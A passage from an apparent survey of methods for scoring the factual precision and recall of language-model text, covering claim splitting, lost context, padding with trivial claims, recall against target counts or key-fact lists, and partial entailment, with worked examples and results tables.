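Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the splitter's mistakes don't lower the writer's score. With FActScore's prompt, this raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. But most of that gain probably came from refusals among the biographies, such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters had also turned into claims. ChatGPT refused about one prompt in seven, while InstructGPT, which almost never refused, gained only 0.4 points.

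"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" proposes a measure of splitting quality called DecompScore, which is the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. The prompt based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism scores highest, at 42.3. But a splitter can raise its DecompScore by adding trivial or overlapping claims, since the original sentences support those too.

### Claims that lose their context

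A very short claim can look true because it no longer contains the detail that made it false. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a verifier may accept it based on evidence about another Ann Jansson.

Gunjal and Durrett want each claim to identify its people, places and events without help from the surrounding text, and to add as little as possible in doing so. More exactly, among the rewordings that are clear enough, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both conditions, but adding her date of birth and her club would violate the second, because few documents about her would confirm every detail.

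The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The alternatives tested included the rewording prompt from SAFE, a successor to FActScore that checks claims with web searches.

| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
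|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Reworded with SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Reworded with a simple request for context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

The verifier accepted 78% of unsupported claims when they were atomic and 61% when they were molecular, though the shared names made the test unusually hard. The simple request for context did slightly better overall, but it often added too much. Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 claims by hand and judged 56% of the versions from the simple request overloaded, compared with 24% of the molecular ones.

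Overloading matters because a claim then fails if any added detail lacks support. For example, "The album was released in 2018" may become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence includes the date but not that the album is a compilation, the verifier will reject the claim even though the date is correct. In a test with evidence written to expose this problem, unnecessary details caused such rejections for 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple request.

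Metropolitansky and Larson think people can't reliably judge whether a claim has enough context. Their example is a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supported government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare. Their test therefore checks each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the available context added, and compares the verdicts.

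They applied this test to four extraction methods, using Google searches for evidence. Depending on the method, 6.5% to 7.4% of claims passed as extracted but failed with full context, and 4.5% to 5.9% did the reverse. These opposite changes partly cancel out in an average score, as a verifier's errors do.

Checking a summary against a single source reduces the risk of confusing two people or things, but doesn't remove it. If the inspection report covered two bridges and only the second closed on 13 March, the claim "The bridge closed on 13 March" would pass even if the summary was about the first.

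### Claims that hold too much

Splitting too little leaves the mixed statements that FActScore was designed to avoid. In the bridge example, the single claim about the closure fails because its date is wrong, although the rest is correct. Verifiers can also pass a claim that is partly false. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims before fact-checking, describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its misclassified claims.

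Splitting a claim into parts helps catch a false part only if the separate verdicts are combined sensibly. *CREDENCE* describes a rule that refutes the whole claim if any part is refuted. Elsewhere it describes taking the majority verdict, under which a claim with two supported parts and one false part would still count as supported.

*TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid both overloaded claims and claims without context. It records a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers such as dates separately. In the bridge example, the date would be a qualifier of the closure, so a verifier could check the date in context and reject it without rejecting the closure.

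Even a sensible split doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some earlier studies found improvements and others found declines. *DnDScore* (2024), which describes a related method, reports that Hu, Long and Wang's own experiments found a trade-off between accuracy and noise.

Splitting a sentence into separate facts can make a verifier reject more supported sentences. Suppose a sentence contains four supported facts, and a verifier accepts each one 95% of the time. *MiniCheck* tested splitting with the rule that a sentence passes only if all its facts pass. Under that rule, the sentence passes 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A verifier that accepts more than 81% of such sentences whole would do better on them without splitting. Splitting helps with false sentences, because rejecting one part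 is enough to reject the whole sentence.

The evidence also has to match the smaller claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 by 0.06 on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding parts without evidence or labels of their own lowered F1 by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse, mainly because some of the sub-questions drew the model away from the central fact.

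The right claim size may therefore depend on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) replaces the fixed splitting prompt with a small trained component that adjusts how far to split. This might produce better verdicts, but two papers that used it with different verifiers would be counting claims of different sizes.

### What counts as a claim

FActScore's prompt turns everything in a text into claims, which suits biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that the same approach, which SAFE inherited, produces statements such as "3.2 is a number" from other kinds of text. The approach also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to Longwood House being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

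VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state, with the details of time, place and identity needed to recognise it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." remains a single claim, and all its parts need support. The model is given up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore extracted an average of 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence from biographies, but only 0.03 from short stories. FActScore would have tried to check claims about the stories' plots as well.

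Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the test favoured VeriScore because the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and the researchers omitted SAFE's last step, which removes irrelevant claims, to save money. The researchers argue that this step also discards verifiable claims, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeats this criticism.

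Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, works in three stages. It first removes opinions and other uncheckable content from each sentence. It then discards any sentence whose ambiguity the context can't resolve. Finally, it splits the remaining sentences into claims, with any inferred context in square brackets. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company advanced both fields or that each advanced a different one. If the context doesn't show which, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence.

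One study compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The last column shows how many of the answers' checkable details the claims covered.

| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
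| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

A false detail that never becomes a claim cannot lower precision, so VeriScore could miss many errors here. DnD misses fewer details, but about 3,000 of its claims don't follow from the answers, and a metric would count them as the chatbot's errors. Claimify comes closest to avoiding both problems. But its developers designed the tests and used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to grade them. Their hand checks mostly agreed with the grading, including on 75 of 80 entailment verdicts.

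Claimify's practice of discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense for fact-checking, where a wrong interpretation leads to a wrong verdict. It is less suitable for grading summaries, because an unclear sentence is itself a fault and discarding it hides any errors it contains.

More recent splitters still make mistakes, but often small ones. *VetScore* (2026), a metric for veterinary answers, includes a manual check of 120 split passages, 11 of which had problems. The most common problem was a slight change of meaning. Correcting the claims changed the score by 0.07 on average for the affected passages, and by 0.006 over all 120.

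### Inflating precision with trivial claims

A model can also raise its precision by writing sentences that are almost certain to be true. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. To see how far this could go, they trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious facts or repetitions. GPT-2 was already obsolete and had far less information about the people concerned.

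Their remedy, also called Core, filters the claims before verification. It starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements:

weight = the smallest value of −log p(claim | statement) over the statements in the list

Here p is a model's estimate of the probability that the claim is true given the statement. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core then selects the claims that give the highest total weight without any selected claim entailing another. The original text must also support the selected claims, and Core excludes claims that already follow from the list.

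| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies score far higher than Mistral's normal ones. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, perhaps because a model must produce at least one correct fact before repeating it can raise the score.

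Core also changes the score of honest text. When Jiang and colleagues used SAFE to score Mistral's normal answers to medical questions, Core lowered the precision from 83.4% to 71.3%. This may be partly because Core removes easy but useful facts. It can also make scoring harsher by reducing overlapping claims to one. For example, a splitter might turn a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. If the text had the wrong year, three of the four claims would still be true, and the precision would be 0.75. Core would normally keep only the most detailed claim, which includes the wrong year, so the precision would be 0.

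### Comparing scores across papers

Splitting also affects recall when a model extracts the key facts from the source. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), six models extracted claims from the same Arabic articles, then judged whether summaries written by five models conveyed those claims. Completeness is the share of claims conveyed.

| Extractor and judge | Claims per article | Average completeness |
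|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.44 | 0.144 |
| Llama-70B | 15.91 | 0.233 |
| Jais-70B | 15.78 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.75 | 0.366 |
| ALLaM | 15.65 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-27B | 13.95 | 0.290 |

A longer list of claims can lower completeness by itself. If a short summary conveys six of 14 main points, its completeness is 0.43. If another extractor also lists eight minor details that the summary omits, completeness falls to 0.27. This may partly explain GPT-4o's low scores.

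The number of claims can't explain the other rows. Llama-70B and ALLaM extracted almost the same number, but ALLaM's average score is more than three times as high. Gemma-27B extracted the fewest claims and still gave lower scores than three judges that extracted more. Because each model both extracted and judged the claims, the data can't separate the effects of the two steps, but ALLaM was probably a much more lenient judge. The 0.798 is the average score ALLaM gave as a judge, although Alotaibi and colleagues treat it as a sign of how complete ALLaM's own summaries are. Those summaries averaged 0.465 across all six judges.

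The paper advises comparing summaries only when the same model has extracted the claims. Even then, only the top and bottom of its ranking are secure. Five of the six judges put ALLaM's summaries first and all six put Jais-70B's last, but the order in between varied.

Scores may not be comparable even when studies use a metric with the same name. VeriScore combines precision with a form of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. Song, Kim and Iyyer set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims, and runs the metric on GPT-5. Suppose a response has 20 claims, 18 of them supported. If K is 20, precision, recall and the score are all 0.90. If K is 15, recall is 1 and the score rises to 0.95. K also depends on which models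 a study includes, so adding a model that makes many claims can raise K and lower the scores of all the others.

A fair comparison therefore requires rescoring the texts with the same splitter, verifier and settings. *MedScore* (2025) partly does this for medical answers by applying the same verification methods to claims from the FActScore, VeriScore and MedScore splitters. When rescoring isn't possible, the number of claims per text can suggest whether two papers split text similarly. Even when the counts are similar, a two-point gap between papers is no larger than the one Wanner and colleagues produced by changing the prompt.

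## Recall and the question of what should have been said

A verifier can compute precision from the claims a text makes. For recall, someone must first decide which facts belong in the text, and that depends on the reader. A contractor repairing a closed bridge may need the inspectors' notes on the handrail, while a commuter only needs to know that the bridge is closed. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to name a definite set of facts that an answer should contain. Metrics therefore use either a target number of facts or a list of facts taken from another text.

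### A target number of facts

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) measures recall against a chosen number of supported claims. The paper introduces LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics, and a checker called SAFE. SAFE splits each sentence of an answer into claims, rewrites each claim to stand alone and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes several search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

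Their score, F1@K, is the F1 of precision and the simple form of recall that VeriScore later adopted. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a way of correcting long answers, gives the formula, where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and K the number that earns full recall:

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is 0.70.

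As long as S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S ÷ (S + N + K), where N is the number of unsupported claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, here 35%. To raise the expected FActScore, the same claim would need a chance above 80%. F1@K therefore removes much of the incentive to say less, but only until the answer reaches K supported claims. After that, recall can't rise, so only precision affects the score.

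| Answer (K = 64) | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Longer | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Twice as long again | 128 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Longer, plus 80 trivial truths | 144 | 16 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The third answer has twice as many unsupported claims as the second and the same score. The fourth gets the best score for padding.

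A bigger problem is that any 64 true claims give full recall. A summary of a long inspection report could make 64 accurate statements about the paint, the lamps and the handrail, never mention that the bridge is closed, and still have a recall of 1. A recall below 1 also doesn't show the writer what to add. The original answer in the table is 24 claims short, but the calculation doesn't identify any missing facts. A fixed K also doesn't suit every question. If a question needs only ten facts, a complete answer gets a recall of 0.16.

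Repetition can also inflate recall. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found 39 problems, many of them overlaps. For example, SAFE listed "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and "A priori knowledge is based on pure reason" separately, so one idea counted twice towards K. They also object that K usually depends on the software and on the models under test, as it does in VeriScore.

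Their replacement uses a separate target, K′, for each answer and lowers recall whenever S differs from it in either direction:

recall = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

The constant γ sets how fast recall falls. With γ at 0.05, for example, recall is 1 when S equals K′, 0.76 when they differ by 10, and 0.24 when they differ by 40.

This solves a different problem from the one F1@K has with omissions. K′ is the number of claims, supported and unsupported, that human annotators found in the answer. If the software counts correctly, K′ minus S is the number of unsupported claims. The answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims gets 0.76 whatever it leaves out, and an answer with only four claims, all true, gets 1. S can exceed K′ only if the software extracts too many claims.

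The formula is more useful for testing the software. Wan and colleagues had annotators correct the claims and verdicts for 400 answers, which gave an average score of 0.79. Their own program gave an average of 0.78, while SAFE gave 0.96 and used nearly nine times as many tokens.

### Matching a summary to key facts

With a list of key facts, an evaluator can identify what a summary omits. In FineSurE, Song and colleagues give a language model the list and the summary, with the summary's sentences numbered. For each key fact, the model answers yes or no to whether the summary conveys it and, if yes, lists the numbers of the sentences that do. FineSurE then scores completeness as the share of key facts matched to at least one sentence, and conciseness as the share of sentences matched to at least one key fact.

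Conciseness is a coarse measure of padding because a sentence needs only one key fact to pass. "The bridge, whose handrail the inspectors photographed and whose lamps date from 1962, is closed" would count as fully concise. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses FineSurE to measure both completeness and conciseness, but points out that neither score checks the summary against the source. Both scores would stay the same if the lamps actually dated from 1982.

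Song and colleagues tested the method on the news summaries that Bhandari and colleagues had annotated by hand. With the human-written key facts, GPT-4's completeness scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.69 with the human scores, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1. On single key facts, GPT-4's labels agreed with the human labels about as well as the crowd workers' labels agreed with one another (alpha 0.65 versus 0.66).

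The yes-or-no questions also seem to work better than asking for an overall grade. In one example from the FineSurE paper, human annotators judged that a summary conveyed eight of ten key facts. FineSurE found seven of them, while GPT-4, when asked to grade completeness from 1 to 5, gave the summary a 2.

When GPT-4 wrote the key facts as well, the correlation for individual summaries fell from 0.69 to 0.57. GPT-4 took its facts from the same human-written summaries as Bhandari and colleagues, so both lists should contain the same information. Much of the drop must therefore come from how the text was split, and some of it from basing the human scores on the human list. The correlation for ranking whole systems fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. A machine-made list seems good enough for comparing systems, but less suitable for judging a single summary.

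### Other answers as the standard

A question to a chatbot often comes without a source document or a human-written summary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, take the key facts from other answers to the same question. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions in two groups:

- **649 questions that people had asked chatbots.** Four language models answered each one, and the list contains every claim from those answers that web searches supported.
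- **447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience.** The list contains the claims from at least two popular answers written by people.

They removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", for which no list could be complete. The table shows results for five of the twelve models they tested, all now outdated.

| Model | Helped write the list for chatbot questions | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
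|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | No | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |

Precision falls by 4 to 8 points between the two groups of questions, and recall by 44 to 61. The main change is that people wrote the Reddit lists, not that the models began to omit most of what matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think human answers vary much more than those of language models. A list of everything two or three people mentioned will include examples and side remarks that a good answer could omit. A recall of 17% against such a list is therefore weak evidence that an answer is inadequate.

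The lists written by models have the opposite bias. GPT-4o leads Mistral 24B by 16 points on the chatbot questions but trails it by one point on Reddit. GPT-4o supplied about a quarter of the key facts for the chatbot questions. Even if it conveyed all of those again, it must also have conveyed roughly 70% of the facts from the other three models, so its own contribution explains only part of the lead. Similar training may explain some of the rest, since language models tend to mention the same things.

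Recall catches failures that precision misses. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the language people used in practice but that no federal law made it official. The checker accepted every claim, for a precision of 100%, but the answer gave no reasons, and its recall was 33.7%.

Key facts also need to keep their conditions. In one example, a statement described what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped buying gold jewellery, but SAFE dropped the condition and extracted only the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more". In a sample of 451 claims from SAFE, annotators judged 12.7% incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. When annotators restored the missing context in a larger set of claims, the verdict changed for about a quarter of the claims they revised, often from supported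 to contradicted.

When a claim on the list has lost a condition, recall can penalize a summary that includes the condition. For example, a summary that says "The road will reopen by September if the steel arrives on time" doesn't entail the claim "The road will reopen by September". VeriFact, the splitting method behind FactRBench, tries to prevent this by having three language models look for missing conditions and relations, such as cause and effect, and then rewriting the claims. Its claims covered 87% of the facts that human annotators had listed, compared with 78% for SAFE's.

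### Finding the claims that convey a fact

Once there is a list, each key fact has to be matched to the text, and several claims may convey it together. A text with 30 claims has over a billion possible combinations, too many to test. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, found that three claims were nearly always enough, and narrow the search in three stages:

1. A program splits the reference answer and the tested answer to the same level of detail and replaces pronouns with names.
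2. For each key fact, it selects a few claims from the tested answer that share words with it.
3. A language model decides whether one of these claims, or several together, entail the key fact.

If the model finds no match, the program repeats the last two stages with claims whose embeddings are similar to the key fact. A fact that still has no match counts as missing.

In their example, the reference answer names Federico Fellini and his film *8½*, while the tested answer credits "Eight and a Half" to "Il Maestro", Fellini's nickname. Embeddings can find this match even though the names differ. The reference also names Ingmar Bergman, but the tested answer mentions only his son, "Bergman Jr." Word matching would select the claim about the son, but the entailment check should reject it.

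Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with word matching and with a single prompt that asks a model to match all the facts at once. The answers in two of their datasets, QAMPARI and RoMQA, are lists, while those in ExpertQA are paragraphs on specialist topics. The table gives each method's F1 for identifying correct matches.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
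| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The correct labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. It agreed closely with the majority of the human annotators, who were the researchers themselves, on 80 pairs from QAMPARI (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and 80 from ExpertQA (0.82). Most disagreements between people and models concerned facts that the answer only partly conveyed. For example, people accepted a description of the town of Pittston that left out its county, while the models rejected it.

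The single prompt did badly on the two list datasets largely because Gemini often matched a key fact to itself in the reference list instead of to something in the tested answer. It therefore reported missing facts as present. On ExpertQA, where this happened less, LongRecall's lead with the same model shrank to 0.11. Splitting up the task helped this model, but a stronger model or a clearer prompt might avoid the mistake.

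### Listing what is missing from a set of documents

Dejl and colleagues start from documents instead of a finished reference answer. This approach also suits summaries, where the documents are the source. They assume the documents contain all the important information along with much that is irrelevant. Each of their three methods lists the facts the answer covers and the facts it misses, and the score is the share covered.

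The most elaborate method builds an entailment graph. A language model splits the answer and the documents into claims and makes each one self-contained. It then rates the documents' claims from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and the program drops those below 3.5. A rating of 3 means a fact could appear in an extended answer but isn't necessary, so the threshold, which users can change, determines what the answer should have said.

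Next, the model checks pairs of claims for entailment. The program draws an arrow from each claim to any claim it entails, and merges claims that entail each other. A fact counts as covered if a path of arrows leads to it from a claim in the answer.

Suppose the inspection report yields three relevant claims: the bridge closed on 3 March, it closed in March, and it closed. Each entails the next. A summary that says only that the bridge closed in March covers two of the three and scores 0.67. If a summary omits the closure, it misses all three claims, but the graph shows that adding the most specific one would cover the others. The researchers call this smallest set of additions a basis, and it is more useful to a writer than a list of three overlapping omissions.

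The graph is expensive to build. With R claims from the answer and C from the documents, the number of entailment checks is:

checks = 2 × R × C + C × (C − 1)

If an answer has 20 claims and the documents have 60, the total is 5,940 checks. Doubling the documents' claims to 120 raises the total to 19,080, because the second term grows with the square of C, the number of claims in the documents.

The second method avoids most of these comparisons by using questions. A model writes questions about the facts in the documents and the answer, then removes duplicate and irrelevant ones. It replies to each question from each text separately, and compares only replies to the same question. With 30 questions, three documents, the answer and one reply per text, that makes 180 pairs. The model also has the whole text when it replies, whereas an entailment check compares two isolated claims.

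The third method uses a single prompt. The model receives the question, the documents and the answer, and directly lists which facts the answer covers and which it omits.

Dejl and colleagues needed answers known to be incomplete to test the methods, so they used two datasets of documents that contradict each other. WikiContradict has pairs of conflicting Wikipedia passages, with human labels that show whether an answer reflects both passages, one or neither. A method's score counts as correct if it is 1 for an answer that reflects both passages, 0 for an answer that reflects neither, and anything in between for an answer that reflects one. ConflictBank has longer, artificially written texts.

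The entailment graph did worst with all five language models tested. The single prompt had the best average result, agreeing with the labels 85% of the time with Llama 4, while the question-based method reached at most 81%. Annotators who manually checked 50 outputs from WikiContradict found no errors in 48% of those from the graph, 66% from the question-based method and 88% from the single prompt.

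Dejl and colleagues attribute the result to context and the number of steps. The graph-based method often misclassified facts because it compared claims in isolation, and it also kept irrelevant facts and dropped relevant ones. The question-based method missed facts that its questions didn't cover and listed others twice. With a single prompt, the model can read everything together, with no earlier steps to introduce mistakes.

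The test also favoured short lists. One question was whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One passage supported yes, the other supported no, and the answer given was yes. The single prompt listed one covered fact and two missing ones, for a score of 0.33. The question-based method listed one covered fact and five missing ones, including irrelevant facts about Windows 11, for a score of 0.17. Both scores count as right because any score between 0 and 1 does. In the manual check, one mistake made the whole output incorrect, so a method that listed more facts had more chances to fail. If each verdict is right 95% of the time, a list of three facts is free of errors 86% of the time and a list of 12 is free of errors 54% of the time.

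The single prompt was less dependable in other ways. On ConflictBank, the question-based method beat it with three of the five models, and a check of some outputs showed that the prompt sometimes missed reworded facts in long texts. Its results also depended more on the choice of model. This reduces the apparent conflict with LongRecall, because asking for everything at once worked well with short passages and a newer model but poorly with long lists and an older one. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so one prompt is probably enough for a wider range of texts now, but neither study can show how much wider.

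Dejl and colleagues then used the two better methods to score answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum. Each question came with three web pages as documents. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the single prompt, probably because the questions covered more details. As with precision, only scores from the same method are comparable.

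The documents limit what these methods can find. To save computation, the researchers summarised the documents before running the tests, so any fact lost at that stage could not count as missing. If a document contains a false statement, an answer that rightly leaves it out loses recall.

### Weighting facts by importance

With a relevance threshold, a fact either counts fully or not at all. Jafari and colleagues give each fact a weight instead. A language model extracts facts from the documents retrieved for a question, and the program groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. The model then rates every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic:

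importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts conveyed ÷ total importance of all the facts

The constants α and β set how much each rating counts. With both at 1, four facts about the bridge might have these weights:

| Key fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| A pier has a crack. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
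| Repairs will take six months. | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The inspectors photographed the handrail. | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A summary that conveys only the first two facts has a weighted recall of 3.75/5.50 = 0.68, and one that conveys only the last two has 0.32. Without weights, both would score 0.50. A fact rated 1 on both scales has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect recall.

Pyramid weights serve the same purpose, but they count how many people included a fact, whereas these weights come from one model's ratings. The relevance and salience ratings may also overlap, because the instructions define salience as how important a sentence is for answering the question, among all the sentences provided. That is close to the definition of relevance.

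Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance and reported ordinary rather than weighted recall for the top fact, the top five and the whole list. The six models they tested conveyed the most important facts more reliably than the full list, which is encouraging because omitting a minor fact does less harm. Salience better predicted which single fact a model would mention, while relevance mattered more for longer lists. But a language model judged importance, and other language models may have similar preferences when choosing what to write, so human ratings would be a stronger test.

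Their main conclusion is that language models do much better on precision than on recall. It holds for all six models on two of the three sets of questions. On biographies, precision ranged from 6% to 14% and recall from 3% to 11%. On LongForm, a set of varied writing tasks, precision ranged from 20% to 33% and recall from 4% to 9%. The figures for LongFact are different:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
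|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% |

Three of the six models have higher recall than precision, and average recall across all six is also higher than average precision (37.0% against 34.9%). Gemini's gap is the widest, partly because it wrote the most, averaging about 60 claims per answer. The reference lists for LongFact averaged 7.4 facts. GPT-4o mini came within two points of Gemini's recall with fewer than 40 claims per answer, so length alone doesn't explain high recall.

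The comparison between precision and recall also depends on how much evidence the search retrieves, because the same documents determine both. Suppose a text makes 20 true claims, each conveying one fact. If the search finds one short page with ten facts and the text conveys five of them, the other 15 claims have no support. If the search finds many pages with 100 facts in total, including all 20 in the text, every claim has support but the text omits 80 facts.

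| Evidence | Facts in the evidence | Facts the text conveys | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short page | 10 | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Many pages | 100 | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

The text is the same in both rows, but its recall is higher than its precision in the first and much lower in the second. The search can therefore affect whether a model appears better at recall or precision.

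Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked the same claims from 100 of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers against a stored collection of web pages and against live Google searches. With live search, the share of supported claims rose from 60% to 76%, and the share the verifier couldn't decide fell from 38% to 18%. Measuring a summary's precision against its source requires no other evidence if the verifier can read the whole source. The summary's recall still depends on how many of the source's facts someone puts on the list.

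## Partial support and partial credit

A summary can also convey part of a key fact, or make a claim that the source supports only in part. Suppose a company's annual report contains the key fact "Revenue rose 12% in 2025". The report fully supports the vaguer claim "Revenue rose", but that claim omits the size of the rise and the year. The claim "Revenue rose 12% in 2025 because of exports" conveys the whole key fact, but the report supports it only in part because the report gives no cause for the rise.

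### Too little detail and too much

Partial entailment occurs when two statements overlap but at least one contains something the other lacks. Extra detail in a claim can lower precision and missing detail can lower recall, because the two metrics test entailment in opposite directions.

| Claim in the summary | Support from the report | Key fact conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 12% in 2025. | Full | All of it |
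| Revenue rose. | Full | Part of it |
| Revenue rose 12% in 2025 because of exports. | Partial | All of it |
| Revenue rose because of exports. | Partial | Part of it |

"Revenue rose" needs more detail, while the claim about exports needs its stated cause removed. A "partial" label is therefore useful only if the reader knows which text the verifier was testing. Usage varies, and in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) an answer is partially supported if it is correct but incomplete.

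The next table gives scores for two single-claim summaries. The key fact splits into three parts (revenue rose, the rise was 12%, it happened in 2025), and the claim about exports adds a fourth, the cause.

| Treatment | Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole claim | Revenue rose. | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | … 12% in 2025 because of exports. | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
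| Half credit for a partial match | Revenue rose. | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| | … 12% in 2025 because of exports. | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Split first, then yes or no | Revenue rose. | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| | … 12% in 2025 because of exports. | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Judging each whole claim yes or no gives both summaries an F1 of zero, the same as a summary that gets everything wrong. Half credit avoids the zero but still gives both the same F1, although one conveys a third of the fact and the other conveys all of it. Splitting the claims into smaller ones gives the two summaries different scores.

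### Splitting, a partial label or a scale

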